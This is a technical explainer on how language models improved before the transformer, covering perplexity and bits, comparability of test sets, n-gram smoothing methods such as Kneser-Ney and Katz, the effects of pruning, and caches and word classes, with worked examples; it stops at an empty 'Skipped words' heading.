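# How far language models improved before the transformer: perplexity, compute and data from n-grams to LSTMs

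## Reading a perplexity score and checking that two scores are comparable

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Speech recognisers use such models to choose between transcriptions that sound alike, and engineers have also used them for machine translation, handwriting recognition and spelling correction. Between the 1980s and 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, language models changed from tables of word counts to neural networks. Researchers adjusted the tables so that word sequences missing from them still received some probability. The first neural networks used a fixed window of previous words, and later ones carried a memory from word to word. Throughout this period, researchers reported progress mostly in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model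 is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

Perplexity is easy to misread because a score depends not only on the model but also on the test text and the conventions for what counts as a word. Changing the text and conventions can shift the score more than a decade of research did.

### From word probabilities to perplexity

A model scores a whole text by the chain rule of probability, which multiplies the probability of each word given everything before it:

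P(w₁ … w_N) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(w_N | w₁ … w_N−1)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is exact, but a model introduces approximation when it shortens or compresses the context, as a trigram model does by using only the previous two words. Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017), in *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, describe language modeling as the search for good ways to decide which contexts to treat as equivalent and to estimate probabilities from them.

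Products of thousands of probabilities are unmanageably small, so researchers take logarithms and average. The result is the cross-entropy, in bits per word, and perplexity is 2 raised to that power:

cross-entropy H = −(1/N) × the sum of log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) over all N test words

perplexity = 2^H

A word to which the model gave probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one at 1/128 costs 7. As Goodman (2001) explains in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, the cross-entropy is also the average number of bits per word that an optimal coder would need to store the test text with the model's help. Take the sentence "The dog barked" and some invented probabilities:

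| Item to predict | Context | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | start of sentence | 1/8 | 3 |
| dog | the | 1/128 | 7 |
| barked | the dog | 1/32 | 5 |
| end of sentence | the dog barked | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 16 bits over four predictions, so the cross-entropy is 4 bits and the perplexity 16.

Two reference points help in reading such a number. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 10,000 words has perplexity 10,000, or 13.3 bits. And a model that gives probability zero to a word that then occurs has infinite perplexity, however well it did on the rest. Short of zero, confident mistakes are still expensive. If the model above had given "barked" a probability of 1/32,768, the perplexity of the sentence would be 91. (Some papers use natural logarithms and report nats, each worth 1.44 bits. The perplexity comes out the same.)

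### Turning percentages into bits

Papers usually report a percentage cut in perplexity. The saving in bits is −log₂(1 − cut), and it does not depend on the starting point: a halving saves exactly 1 bit, from 1,000 to 500 or from 100 to 50. Goodman gives these conversions, among others:

| Bits saved per word | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in perplexity | 6.7% | 13% | 19% | 29% | 41% | 50% |

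A series of improvements is easier to total in bits than in percentage cuts to perplexity, because savings in bits add. If one refinement cuts perplexity by 20% and a second cuts what remains by another 20%, a perplexity of 100 falls to 80 and then to 64, a total cut of 36% rather than 40%. In bits, each refinement saves 0.32, for a total of 0.64. The savings add only when each is measured on top of the previous one. Two methods that each save 0.3 bits over the same baseline may save much less than 0.6 together if both exploit the same regularity in the text.

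Gains also look smaller in bits. A fall in perplexity from 100 to 90 is a 10% reduction, but in bits it is a fall from 6.64 to 6.49, or about 2%. Goodman thought the 2% was the fairer figure because speech recognition errors seem to fall in proportion to entropy. He admitted that he had little evidence for this, and in his own recent experiments perplexity and entropy tracked the error rate equally well. The 2% also understates the improvement, because it measures the saving against zero bits, which no model can reach.

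### The floor under every score

Even a perfect model can't fully predict what a writer will say next. The average uncertainty that remains is the entropy of the source. No model's cross-entropy can be lower than this, so the entropy of English sets a lower limit on every score, though nobody knows its exact value. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a person guess text letter by letter and put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for contexts of about 100 letters, with a warning about sampling error. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 1.75 bits per character from a trigram model trained on 583 million words.

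At Shannon's average of 4.5 letters per word plus a space, his range for the entropy of English is 3.3 to 7.2 bits per word, or a perplexity of about 10 to 140. This range is so wide that it is hard to say how much a model at perplexity 100 could still improve. If the true entropy were 1 bit per character, the lowest achievable perplexity would be about 45, and the fall from 100 to 90 would have eliminated about 13% of the bits that a better model could remove, or about 2% of the total bits.

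The entropy of English remains unsettled even with modern models. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured 2.56 nats per token on fiction, which fits Shannon's rough figure of 1 bit per character. But Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the bits per character on web text keep falling as the context grows to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Shannon's 100-letter context was too short to reveal the lower limit, as were the contexts of nearly every model before 2017.

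### What has to match before two scores are comparable

Goodman's baseline had a perplexity of 95. Rukmini Iyer and Mari Ostendorf, whose techniques he was re-testing, had reported a baseline of 211 from the same training set, but with a different vocabulary and test set. The gap is 1.15 bits. By comparison, the refinements combined in Goodman's best model, which included most of the promising ideas since 1987, saved about 0.76 bits on his largest corpus. He never identified the cause of the gap, which may also have distorted the relative gains. A cache, which raises the probability of recently used words, cut perplexity by 7.8% in his set-up and by 16.7% in theirs, so even percentage reductions cannot safely be compared across set-ups.

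The test text is the most obvious thing to check. Scheibner and colleagues found that the same model needed significantly more bits per character for poems than for web pages or Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues measured their 1.75 bits per character on the Brown Corpus (named for the university), a sample of 500 documents of many kinds. That equals about 10.3 bits for each of the corpus's roughly one million tokens, or a perplexity above 1,200. The figure is so high partly because their model had to predict capital letters, spacing and unfamiliar spellings, which Goodman's models did not, and partly because the Brown Corpus is much more varied than the business news Goodman used. The model's builders also must not know the test text in advance. Brown and colleagues point out that merely taking the vocabulary from the test sample would noticeably lower the score, which would then no longer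 be a valid bound on the entropy.

Perplexity also depends on the vocabulary and on how words outside it are treated. A larger vocabulary spreads the same probability over more candidates, so perplexity tends to rise with vocabulary size. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, therefore recommends using one fixed vocabulary for all experiments where possible. A small vocabulary replaces every rare word with the same "unknown word" symbol, which is far easier to predict than the word itself. Most researchers count that symbol as a word when they compute perplexity, but Goodman skipped unknown words. In the toy sentence, suppose that "barked" is outside the vocabulary and the model gives the unknown symbol a probability of 1/4 in its place. Perplexity is then 9.5 if the symbol is counted and 12.7 if it is skipped, compared with 16 for the model that had to predict "barked" itself.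 On a real test set where 5.8% of the words are unknown, using 10 more bits to identify each one would add 0.58 bits to the average per word and raise perplexity by half.

Leaving out punctuation or sentence ends can change a perplexity score. In the toy example, dropping the end-of-sentence prediction, which contributes only 1 bit, turns 16 bits over four items into 15 bits over three, and perplexity doubles to 32. The effect on real text is smaller, but it also changes relative gains. Goodman's combined model beat his baseline by 41% on text with punctuation and by 38% on a similar set without it.

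The two scores must also use the same unit. Recent models mostly predict subwords, pieces such as "bark" and "ed", and perplexity per piece is lower than perplexity per word even when the model predicts the text equally well. If the loss is 4 bits on "bark" and 1 bit on "ed", the toy sentence's total is still 16 bits, but over five predictions, so the perplexity per piece is 9.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of words instead, as *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) does, gives a perplexity of 16 again. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the same rescaling, along with bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. It presents both as independent of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces.

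Converting scores to a shared unit does not fully remove the effect of vocabulary. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* warns that a change of vocabulary alone can shift word-level perplexity significantly. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) consider models that have learned nothing and assign equal probability to every vocabulary piece. On English web text, the bits per byte of these models still vary with vocabulary size and are lowest near 24,000 pieces. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no metric can be neutral in every sense one would want. Total bits divided by a shared word count still correctly measures how compactly a system encodes a text, but it cannot show that a subword model's small lead over a word model comes from a better network. Most scores from before 2017 are per word, so this problem arises mainly when someone compares them with a modern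 model's score.

A score may also come from a group of models. Interpolation averages the probabilities of several models, with weights chosen on held-out text, and nearly always lowers perplexity. If one model gives "barked" a probability of 1/32 and another gives it 1/8, the equally weighted average is 5/64. That is a surprisal of 3.7 bits, less than the two models' average of 4 bits. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) reports a perplexity of 51.3 for its best single model and 43.8 for the weighted average of all its models. Comparing one paper's interpolated group with another paper's single model therefore favors the group.

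Finally, some models adapt during the test. A cache does so by design, and a network can carry its memory across sentence boundaries or keep updating its weights as it reads. These methods are valid if the model predicts each word before seeing it, but the task is different from predicting isolated sentences. In their 2017 paper, Chelba and colleagues tested a single LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates control what its memory keeps, adds and outputs. Its perplexity was 84 when its memory carried over between sentences and 95 when they reset it at the start of each one, a difference of 0.18 bits per word. Their count-based models treated each sentence separately, so 95 is the score to compare with those models' results.

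### Three test sets

Most of the evidence on this period comes from three collections of text, and their conventions differ on nearly every point above.

| | North American Business news, as Goodman used it | Penn Treebank | One Billion Word Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training words | 100,000 to 284 million | about 929,000 | about 829 million |
| Vocabulary | 58,546 | 10,000 | 793,471 |
| Test words | about 20,000 | 82,430 | 159,658 |
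| Unknown words | skipped | counted, 5.8% of test | counted, 0.28% of test |
| Punctuation | kept in the main runs | removed | kept |
| Sentence order | every fiftieth sentence | original | shuffled |

North American Business news is newspaper text that speech researchers shared in the 1990s. Goodman trained on four different amounts of it, so his results are unusually good evidence of how a method's value changes with the amount of data. His test set is small, however, at 20,000 words. He took every fiftieth sentence because that many consecutive words would have covered only a few articles.

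The Penn Treebank is the standard small test of the neural era. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) describes the version that nearly everyone used, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues prepared in 2010. They put all words in lower case, replaced numbers with N, removed punctuation and kept only the 10,000 most frequent words. This made the text artificially simple, with few rare names, so a score on it is a poor guide to performance on ordinary text.

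To build the One Billion Word Benchmark, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues removed duplicate sentences from about 2.9 billion words of public text, replaced words that occurred fewer than three times with the unknown symbol, and shuffled the sentences. Because of the shuffling, recurrent networks gain nothing from their ability to remember earlier sentences.

### What a score leaves out: training compute

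Perplexity does not measure training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Papers from this period seldom report it. When they give the number of processors and the running time, multiplying the two gives processor-hours, a rough substitute. For example, three hours on 100 processors is 300 processor-hours. Processor-hours are a poor measure across different machines, since a processor from 2013 did far more arithmetic in an hour than one from 1995. They can also be misleading within a single study. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues list hours and processors for each of their models, but caution that the times depend on how each program was written and are not necessarily comparable.

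## Setting a fair n-gram baseline: from Katz to Kneser-Ney smoothing

Even on a shared test set, a new method's gain depends on the older model it is compared with. For most of this period, that was an n-gram model, which predicts a word from the previous n−1 words (one word for a bigram model) using counts from the training text. Two n-gram models with the same context length and training text can differ by 0.2 bits per word or more because they treat rare and missing word sequences differently. Much of a new method's apparent gain can therefore come from comparing it with a weak n-gram model.

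### Why counting alone gives zeros

The simplest estimate of a word's probability is the fraction of times it followed the context in training:

P(w | v) = c(v w) / c(v)

Here c(v w) is the number of times the word v came directly before w, and c(v) is the number of times v occurred. Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood estimate because no other choice of probabilities makes the training text more probable.

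Chen and Goodman (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, use a corpus of three sentences to show why bigram models need smoothing: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". One sentence in three starts with "John", "read" always follows "John", "a" follows "read" two times in three, "book" follows "a" half the time, and "book" ends the sentence half the time. The bigram estimate for "John read a book" is therefore 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 0.06. "Cher read a book" gets zero, because "Cher" appears only once, at the end of a sentence. A speech recogniser using this model could never output that sentence, however clear the recording.

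More text helps less than one might expect, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion trigrams and no corpus of the period came near that size. In *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, the journal version of the same work, Chen and Goodman (1999) found that trigrams missing from the training text still accounted for about 40% of the cross-entropy after training on 10 million sentences.

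Counting also overestimates some probabilities. If "party on" occurs 20 times and one of those is "party on Stan", the estimate of 1/20 for "Stan" is almost certainly far too high. Smoothing corrects both errors by moving probability from sequences that occurred in training to sequences that did not.

The crudest way to do this, add-one smoothing, is to count every pair once more than it occurred. In the three-sentence corpus, this gives "Cher read a book" a probability of 0.00003 and lowers "John read a book" to 0.0001. With a realistic vocabulary, the added counts far outnumber the real ones. If a context occurs 100 times and the vocabulary has 10,000 words, 99% of the probability comes from the added counts. Chen and Goodman found that add-one smoothing performed much worse than even a simple alternative, except when training data was plentiful.

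### Jelinek-Mercer interpolation

In 1980 Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer proposed averaging the estimate from a long context with the estimate from a shorter one. For word pairs:

P(w | v) = λ(v) × c(v w)/c(v) + (1 − λ(v)) × P(w)

P(w) is the word's share of the whole corpus. A trigram model repeats the step, mixing its trigram estimate with the smoothed bigram estimate. A last step can mix in a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so that no word in it has zero probability.

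Suppose "on" occurs 100 times in a corpus of 100,000 words, but never before "Tuesday", which occurs 20 times elsewhere. If the weight λ for "on" is 0.7, the probability of "Tuesday" after "on" is 0.3 × 20/100,000, or 0.00006.

The weights have to be fitted on text held out from the training data. Raw counts always fit the training text best, so fitting the weights there would push λ to 1 and remove the smoothing. A separate weight for each context generally works badly, and so does a single weight for all of them. The usual compromise is to group contexts by how often they occurred and fit one weight per group.

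### Good-Turing counts and Katz back-off

A different approach starts by asking how far to trust a small count. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, replaces a count of r with a corrected count r*:

r* = (r + 1) × nᵣ₊₁ / nᵣ

The symbol nᵣ stands for the number of different n-grams that occurred exactly r times. The invented corpus contains 10,000 distinct word pairs, of which 6,000 occur once, 1,000 twice, 400 three times and 220 four times. A pair that occurred once then counts as 2 × 1,000/6,000 = 0.33 occurrences, one that occurred twice as 1.2, and one that occurred three times as 2.2. The probability left over for all unseen pairs together is n₁ divided by the size of the corpus. This is the share of the text made up of pairs that occurred once, here 6%.

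Slava Katz, who worked on IBM's speech recognisers, turned this into a full language model. The method of Katz (1987), in *Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data for the Language Model Component*, has two cases:

P(w | v) = dᵣ × c(v w)/c(v), if the pair v w occurred r times in training

P(w | v) = α(v) × P(w), if it never occurred

The factor α(v) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The discount ratio dᵣ is close to r*/r for small counts. Katz treated counts above a limit k as reliable and left them alone, and recommended a k of about 5. Leaving them alone would shrink the probability available for unseen pairs, so he adjusted the other ratios to restore it:

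dᵣ = (r*/r − A) / (1 − A), where A = (k + 1) × nₖ₊₁ / n₁

This design is called back-off because the model falls back on the shorter context only when the longer sequence is missing. Jelinek-Mercer interpolation always uses both the shorter and the longer context.

Katz's own evidence was slight. He trained on about 750,000 words of office correspondence and tested on 100 sentences. His trigram model had a perplexity of 88, against 89 for Jelinek-Mercer and 91 for a third method. His lead over Jelinek-Mercer was 0.02 bits per word. He concluded only that back-off did at least as well as the other two methods and was much easier to build. Speech researchers adopted it widely.

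### Absolute discounting

In the invented corpus, the Good-Turing correction removes 0.67 from a count of one, 0.8 from a count of two and 0.8 from a count of three. The amount barely changes. Hermann Ney, Ute Essen and Reinhard Kneser built a simpler method on this regularity in the early 1990s. Absolute discounting subtracts the same amount D, between 0 and 1, from every count above zero and hands the proceeds to the shorter context:

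P(w | v) = max(c(v w) − D, 0)/c(v) + γ(v) × P(w)

γ(v) = D × (number of distinct words that followed v) / c(v)

Ney and his colleagues estimated D as n₁/(n₁ + 2n₂), which gives 6,000/8,000 = 0.75 for the invented corpus.

The left-over weight γ can now be calculated from the counts instead of being fitted group by group. If 40 distinct words followed "on" in its 100 occurrences, the method subtracts 0.75 forty times, and γ is 0.75 × 40/100 = 0.30. With only two distinct followers in 100 occurrences, γ would be 0.015. The first context should get more left-over weight because a word that has already had many different followers is more likely to have another new one. Witten-Bell smoothing, which came from text compression, also sets its weight from the number of distinct followers. It would give the shorter context a weight of 40/140, or 0.29, after "on".

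### Kneser-Ney smoothing

All these methods base their shorter-context estimates on how often a word occurred. This is a flaw because those estimates matter most when the longer context provides no evidence. "Francisco" may be common in a newspaper, but it nearly always follows "San", so its total count is a poor guide to whether it will follow some other word.

Kneser and Ney (1995), in *Improved backing-off for M-gram language modeling*, proposed a distribution made for the purpose. In the shorter context, a word's probability depends on how many different words it has followed:

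P_KN(w | v) = max(c(v w) − D, 0)/c(v) + γ(v) × (distinct words that preceded w) / (distinct word pairs in the corpus)

In the invented corpus, "Francisco" occurs 50 times, always after the same word, and "Tuesday" occurs 20 times, after 15 different words. Neither has ever followed "on", so the first term is zero for both and their probabilities come only from the left-over weight of 0.30.

| | Francisco | Tuesday |
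|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in 100,000 words | 50 | 20 |
| Distinct preceding words | 1 | 15 |
| Share of all words | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Probability after "on", from raw counts | 0.00015 | 0.00006 |
| Share of the 10,000 distinct pairs | 0.0001 | 0.0015 |
| Probability after "on", Kneser-Ney | 0.00003 | 0.00045 |

With raw counts, "on Francisco" is two and a half times as likely as "on Tuesday", but with Kneser-Ney smoothing "on Tuesday" is fifteen times as likely. If the test text contains "on Tuesday", encoding "Tuesday" takes 2.9 fewer bits with Kneser-Ney.

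The rule also has a mathematical justification. Kneser and Ney required that the smoothed model, averaged over all contexts in the training text, predict each word as often as it really occurred. Discounting 10,000 distinct pairs by 0.75 each frees 7,500 counts for redistribution. "Francisco" loses 0.75 of a count, because it appears in only one distinct pair. If it then received 0.0005 of the 7,500, it would get back 3.75, and the model would predict 53 occurrences where there were 50. "Tuesday" loses 0.75 fifteen times, or 11.25 counts, and would get back only 1.5, leaving 10.25 predicted occurrences where there were 20. The predicted totals match the real ones only if each word gets back what it lost, which happens when its share of the freed counts equals its share of distinct pairs. With Kneser-Ney shares, "Francisco" receives 0.75 and "Tuesday" 11.25.

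Kneser and Ney reported that, compared with ordinary back-off distributions, their method lowered perplexity by about 10%, or 0.15 bits per word, and reduced word errors in speech recognition by about 5%.

Kneser and Ney's original version used back-off. Chen and Goodman rewrote it as interpolation, the form in the formula above, in which the shorter context contributes to every word's probability. This form satisfies the averaging condition exactly, whereas the 1995 derivation needed an approximation. For longer contexts, Chen and Goodman applied the same idea at each level, so the bigram part of a trigram model counts how many different words preceded each pair.

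They then replaced the single discount with three, for n-grams that occurred once, twice, and three or more times. This is modified Kneser-Ney smoothing. With Y = n₁/(n₁ + 2n₂), the discounts can come straight from the training counts:

D₁ = 1 − 2Y × n₂/n₁

D₂ = 2 − 3Y × n₃/n₂

D₃₊ = 3 − 4Y × n₄/n₃

For the invented corpus these are 0.75, 1.1 and 1.35. Fitting the three values on held-out text instead works slightly better.

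### Chen and Goodman's comparison

Before the late 1990s, nobody could say with confidence which smoothing method was best, because most papers compared only two methods on one or two corpora at a single training size. Chen and Goodman published a broader comparison in 1996 and extended it in 1998 and 1999. They implemented all the common methods themselves and ran them on four corpora.

| Corpus | Kind of text | Words | Vocabulary |
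|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | samples from many sources | 1 million | 53,850 |
| North American Business news | newspapers and news agency reports | 243 million | 20,000 |
| Switchboard | telephone conversations | 3 million | 9,800 |
| Broadcast News | television and radio transcripts | 130 million | 50,000 |

Training sets ranged from 100 sentences to 10 million on the business news. Each test set had 2,500 sentences, or about 50,000 words, and each method's settings were tuned on separate held-out text. Poor settings worsened results by anywhere from a few hundredths of a bit to more than a bit, and the best setting changed with the size of the training set. A gap of 0.02 bits like the one in Katz's paper could easily come from tuning alone.

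Chen and Goodman measured each method against a simple form of Jelinek-Mercer smoothing with a single weight at each context length. They repeated some experiments ten times on separate pieces of text. On Broadcast News, the scores varied a lot from piece to piece, but the differences between methods varied little, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single perplexity.

Kneser-Ney smoothing and its modified form beat every other method on all four corpora, at every training size, for both bigrams and trigrams. The modified form consistently did better than the original, though its lead shrank on very large training sets. Katz and the full version of Jelinek-Mercer generally came next, and their order depended on the amount of data. For trigrams on the two news corpora, Jelinek-Mercer did better than Katz below roughly 50,000 to 100,000 sentences and worse above that. Katz's 1987 test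 could not have shown this dependence on data size because it used one corpus at one size.

The best smoothing method could beat a mediocre one by 0.2 bits of cross-entropy or more. Chen and Goodman tested 20 trigram models, built with four smoothing methods at five training sizes, in a speech recogniser. Word error rate fell nearly linearly with cross-entropy, by about 5.4 percentage points per bit, so a 0.2-bit improvement lowered it by about one point. That supports using cross-entropy to compare smoothing methods, but all 20 models were trigrams, and the result may not carry over to other kinds of model.

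### Why interpolation handles low counts better

Chen and Goodman also explained the ranking. They grouped the n-grams in a test set of about 10 million words by how often each had occurred in training, then checked whether each model gave each group the right total probability and divided that total well among the group's members.

Overall, the ideal discount rises quickly over the smallest counts and then levels off, much as absolute discounting assumes. Jelinek-Mercer and Witten-Bell smoothing instead remove a fixed fraction of every count within a given context. With a weight of 0.7, they subtract 0.3 from a count of one, which is too little, and 30 from a count of 100, which is far too much. Katz's Good-Turing discounts came closest to the ideal for high counts, and both his method and modified Kneser-Ney were close to it for low counts.

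Katz smoothing did poorly at dividing probability among words. Suppose that "every" and "stilts" each occurred once after "on" in the invented corpus, and that "every" has followed 200 different words while "stilts" has followed only "on". A back-off model with a discount of 0.75 gives each 0.25/100, or 0.0025, because it ignores the shorter context for any pair it has seen. But a single occurrence is weak evidence, and the shorter context helps indicate which of the two was a fluke. An interpolated Kneser-Ney model adds 0.30 × 200/10,000 for "every", for a total of 0.0085, but adds only 0.00003 for "stilts".

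Interpolation worked better for some smoothing methods and back-off for others. The back-off versions usually got each group's total closer to the ideal, which worked against interpolation's advantage. Modified Kneser-Ney was always better with interpolation, and Witten-Bell was always better with back-off. Absolute discounting did better with interpolation on small training sets and with back-off on large ones. The count of distinct preceding words, which Kneser and Ney introduced, had the largest effect of any single factor. It helped most on n-grams that never occurred in training, which account for a large part of the total cross-entropy even in big corpora.

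### Smoothing decides how much context is useful

A fair baseline also needs the right context length, which depends on the smoothing. Goodman tested models up to 20-grams with both Katz and interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing on his four different-sized sets of business news. Katz models performed best near the trigram and got worse with longer contexts, while Kneser-Ney models almost never got worse, even at 20-grams.

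Low counts are again the cause. Longer sequences are more likely to have occurred exactly once, and back-off handles those cases badly. Some earlier researchers had found little benefit in contexts longer than two words, and Goodman attributed this partly to the smoothing they used.

Kneser-Ney models gained more from longer n-grams when they had more training text. With 100,000 words, the gains stopped at trigrams. With 284 million words, moving from 4-grams to 5-grams lowered entropy by 0.06 bits, 6-grams lowered it by another 0.02, and 7-grams by another 0.01. Goodman considered only the first gain large enough to matter and settled on 5-grams for much of his later work. He also dropped the three separate discounts because they would have nearly tripled the number of settings to tune and, in a pilot study, did not help once he had combined many techniques.

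From 1995 onward, an interpolated Kneser-Ney 5-gram is a fair baseline for a corpus of tens of millions of words or more. A trigram is enough for a very small corpus. Before 1995, a well-tuned Katz or Jelinek-Mercer trigram was about the best simple model available. Goodman still used a Katz trigram as his baseline in 2001. Part of his combined model's 0.76-bit improvement on his largest corpus therefore came from better smoothing and longer contexts, and the rest came from additions such as caches and word classes.

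On the One Billion Word Benchmark, Chelba and colleagues reported a perplexity of 67.6 for a Kneser-Ney 5-gram and 79.9 for a Katz 5-gram, a gap of 0.24 bits per word. A new model with a perplexity 15% lower than the Katz model's would only have matched Kneser-Ney. Some of this gap may come from the context length, since Katz smoothing works poorly with 5-grams.

### Pruning can reverse the ranking

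These results hold for models that keep every n-gram. The full Kneser-Ney model on the One Billion Word Benchmark stores 1.1 billion n-grams, which is too many for most practical systems. Engineers therefore prune the model by deleting some n-grams, and it falls back on shorter contexts when it needs one that was deleted.

The simplest form of pruning drops n-grams below some count. Katz reported that discarding all n-grams that occurred only once saved a lot of space without harming his model. Chen and Goodman found that the effect depends on the smoothing. Their simple Jelinek-Mercer baseline handled trigrams that occurred once so badly that dropping them improved it at most training sizes. Modified Kneser-Ney, which makes good use of these trigrams, tended to get worse as they dropped more, though with cutoffs of one or two the loss was small compared with the space saved.

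A more selective method came from Andreas Stolcke. As Stolcke (2000), in *Entropy-based Pruning of Backoff Language Models*, describes it, the program calculates how much the perplexity on the training text would change without each n-gram and deletes those that matter less than a chosen threshold. When Chelba and colleagues applied this kind of pruning heavily, the order of the two methods flipped:

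| 5-gram model, One Billion Word Benchmark | 1.1 billion n-grams | 15 million n-grams | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated Kneser-Ney | 67.6 | 243.2 | 1.85 |
| Katz | 79.9 | 127.5 | 0.67 |

Pruning took Kneser-Ney from 0.24 bits ahead of Katz to 0.93 bits behind. A neural network with a perplexity of 120 would have half the perplexity of the pruned Kneser-Ney model and narrowly beat the pruned Katz model, but its perplexity would be much higher than that of either unpruned model. Readers can therefore tell little about the strength of a baseline from the name of its smoothing method unless the paper also reports how many n-grams the model kept.

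The reversal also occurs outside that benchmark. *Smoothed marginal distribution constraints for language modeling* (Roark, Allauzen and Riley, 2013) reproduces results from a 2010 study of 4-gram models trained on 128 million words of Broadcast News and pruned to about 1.3% of their n-grams.

| Smoothing method | Full model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute discounting, back-off | 120.5 | 197.3 |
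| Witten-Bell, back-off | 118.8 | 196.3 |
| Katz | 119.8 | 198.1 |
| Kneser-Ney, back-off | 114.5 | 285.1 |
| Kneser-Ney, interpolated | 115.8 | 274.3 |

The full Kneser-Ney models led by about 5 points here, a much smaller margin than on the One Billion Word Benchmark. After pruning, both the back-off and the interpolated versions trailed by 75 points or more. Absolute discounting subtracts from counts in the same way but did not deteriorate this sharply, so the damage must come from what distinguishes Kneser-Ney, its special distribution for shorter contexts.

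Roark and colleagues give two reasons. One is that the pruning program uses the frequency of an n-gram's context to judge how much the n-gram matters, and it normally calculates that frequency from the model's own short-context probabilities. In a Kneser-Ney model, those probabilities reflect the variety of a word's neighbors instead of how often the word occurs. In the invented corpus, the program would underestimate the frequency of "Francisco" by a factor of five and overestimate that of "Tuesday" by a factor of seven and a half. It would then delete useful n-grams that begin with "Francisco" and keep dispensable ones that begin with "Tuesday".

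Roark and colleagues think the other reason may be more important. Kneser-Ney smoothing gives "Francisco" a low probability in the shorter context because the pair "San Francisco" already accounts for its occurrences. If pruning deletes that pair, the model falls back on the low probability and underestimates how often "Francisco" follows "San".

Google's voice search recogniser could hold only about 0.1% of the n-grams in the full model. In *Query Language Modeling for Voice Search*, Chelba, Schalkwyk and colleagues report that at this level of pruning the choice of smoothing changed recognition accuracy by about 10% in relative terms. They chose Katz smoothing, which was then more than 20 years old.

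Researchers soon found partial remedies. In *Pruning of KN-smoothed models*, Stolcke (2010) announced an option in SRILM, a widely used language modeling toolkit, that takes the context frequencies from a separate model without Kneser-Ney smoothing. This deals with the first cause but not the second. Roark and colleagues instead prune first, then adjust the shorter-context probabilities so that the smaller model again predicts words at the right overall rates. Their method lowered both perplexity and word errors for heavily pruned models, but it has to start from a model with another kind of smoothing, because the adjustment needs ordinary word frequencies and a Kneser-Ney model no longer contains them.

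## Adding up the refinements of n-gram models

Even with Kneser-Ney smoothing, a 5-gram model uses only the previous four words and treats "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" as unrelated symbols. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers developed caches, word classes, skipped-word contexts, sentence mixtures and word triggers to address these faults. Most papers tested one refinement against a plain trigram, so nobody knew how much the refinements would help in combination until Goodman implemented most of them in one system.

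### Caches of recent words

A writer who has just used a word is likely to use it again. A cache model, which Roland Kuhn proposed in 1988, builds a small second model from the current document and averages it with the main one:

P(w | history) = λ × P_main(w | last few words) + (1 − λ) × (times w has occurred in this document) / (words in this document so far)

In the invented corpus used above, the Kneser-Ney model gave "Tuesday" a probability of 0.00045 after "on". Suppose "Tuesday" has occurred twice in the first 200 words of the current document. With λ at 0.9, its probability becomes 0.9 × 0.00045 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.0014, so it takes 1.6 fewer bits to encode. Every word that has not yet occurred in the document loses a tenth of its probability and takes 0.15 more bits.

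Most of a cache's benefit comes from rare words, because a repeated "the" gives a model almost no information. Rosenfeld (1994), in *Adaptive Statistical Language Modeling*, cached only rare words and got a lower perplexity than with an ordinary cache. A cache can also hold word pairs and triples, and Goodman found that a trigram cache reduced entropy nearly twice as much as a cache of single words. His caches reduced entropy by up to 0.6 bits per word with 100,000 words of training text and by up to 0.23 bits with 284 million. The gain shrinks because a larger corpus improves the main model but not the cache, which uses only the current document.

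### Word classes

If "party on Wednesday" and "party on Friday" occurred in training, "party on Tuesday" is plausible even if it never did. A class model groups similar words and predicts the group first. In the version that IBM researchers introduced, with capital letters for classes:

P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) ≈ P(W₃ | W₁ W₂) × P(w₃ | W₃)

Suppose weekday names followed "on" in 5 of its 100 occurrences in the invented corpus, and "Tuesday" accounts for a fifth of all weekday names. With only "on" as context, the class estimate for "Tuesday" is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, about 22 times the Kneser-Ney estimate. Class estimates are crude for common phrases, so builders average them with estimates from an ordinary word model.

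A program usually finds the classes by searching for the grouping that gives the training text the lowest perplexity. The best grouping depends on whether the words are being predicted or serving as context. For example, "a" and "an" follow much the same words, so they belong in the same class when the model predicts them. As context, they need separate classes because hardly any word can follow both.

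Goodman compared nine ways of using classes. The best saved about 0.2 bits on small training sets and 0.1 on the largest, and it beat IBM's simple formula by at most 0.05 bits. Rosenfeld (2000), in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, reports a similar reduction in perplexity of about 10%, or 0.15 bits. He also notes that rare words have the most to gain from sharing evidence with similar words, but occur too rarely for a program to classify them correctly.

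### Skipped words

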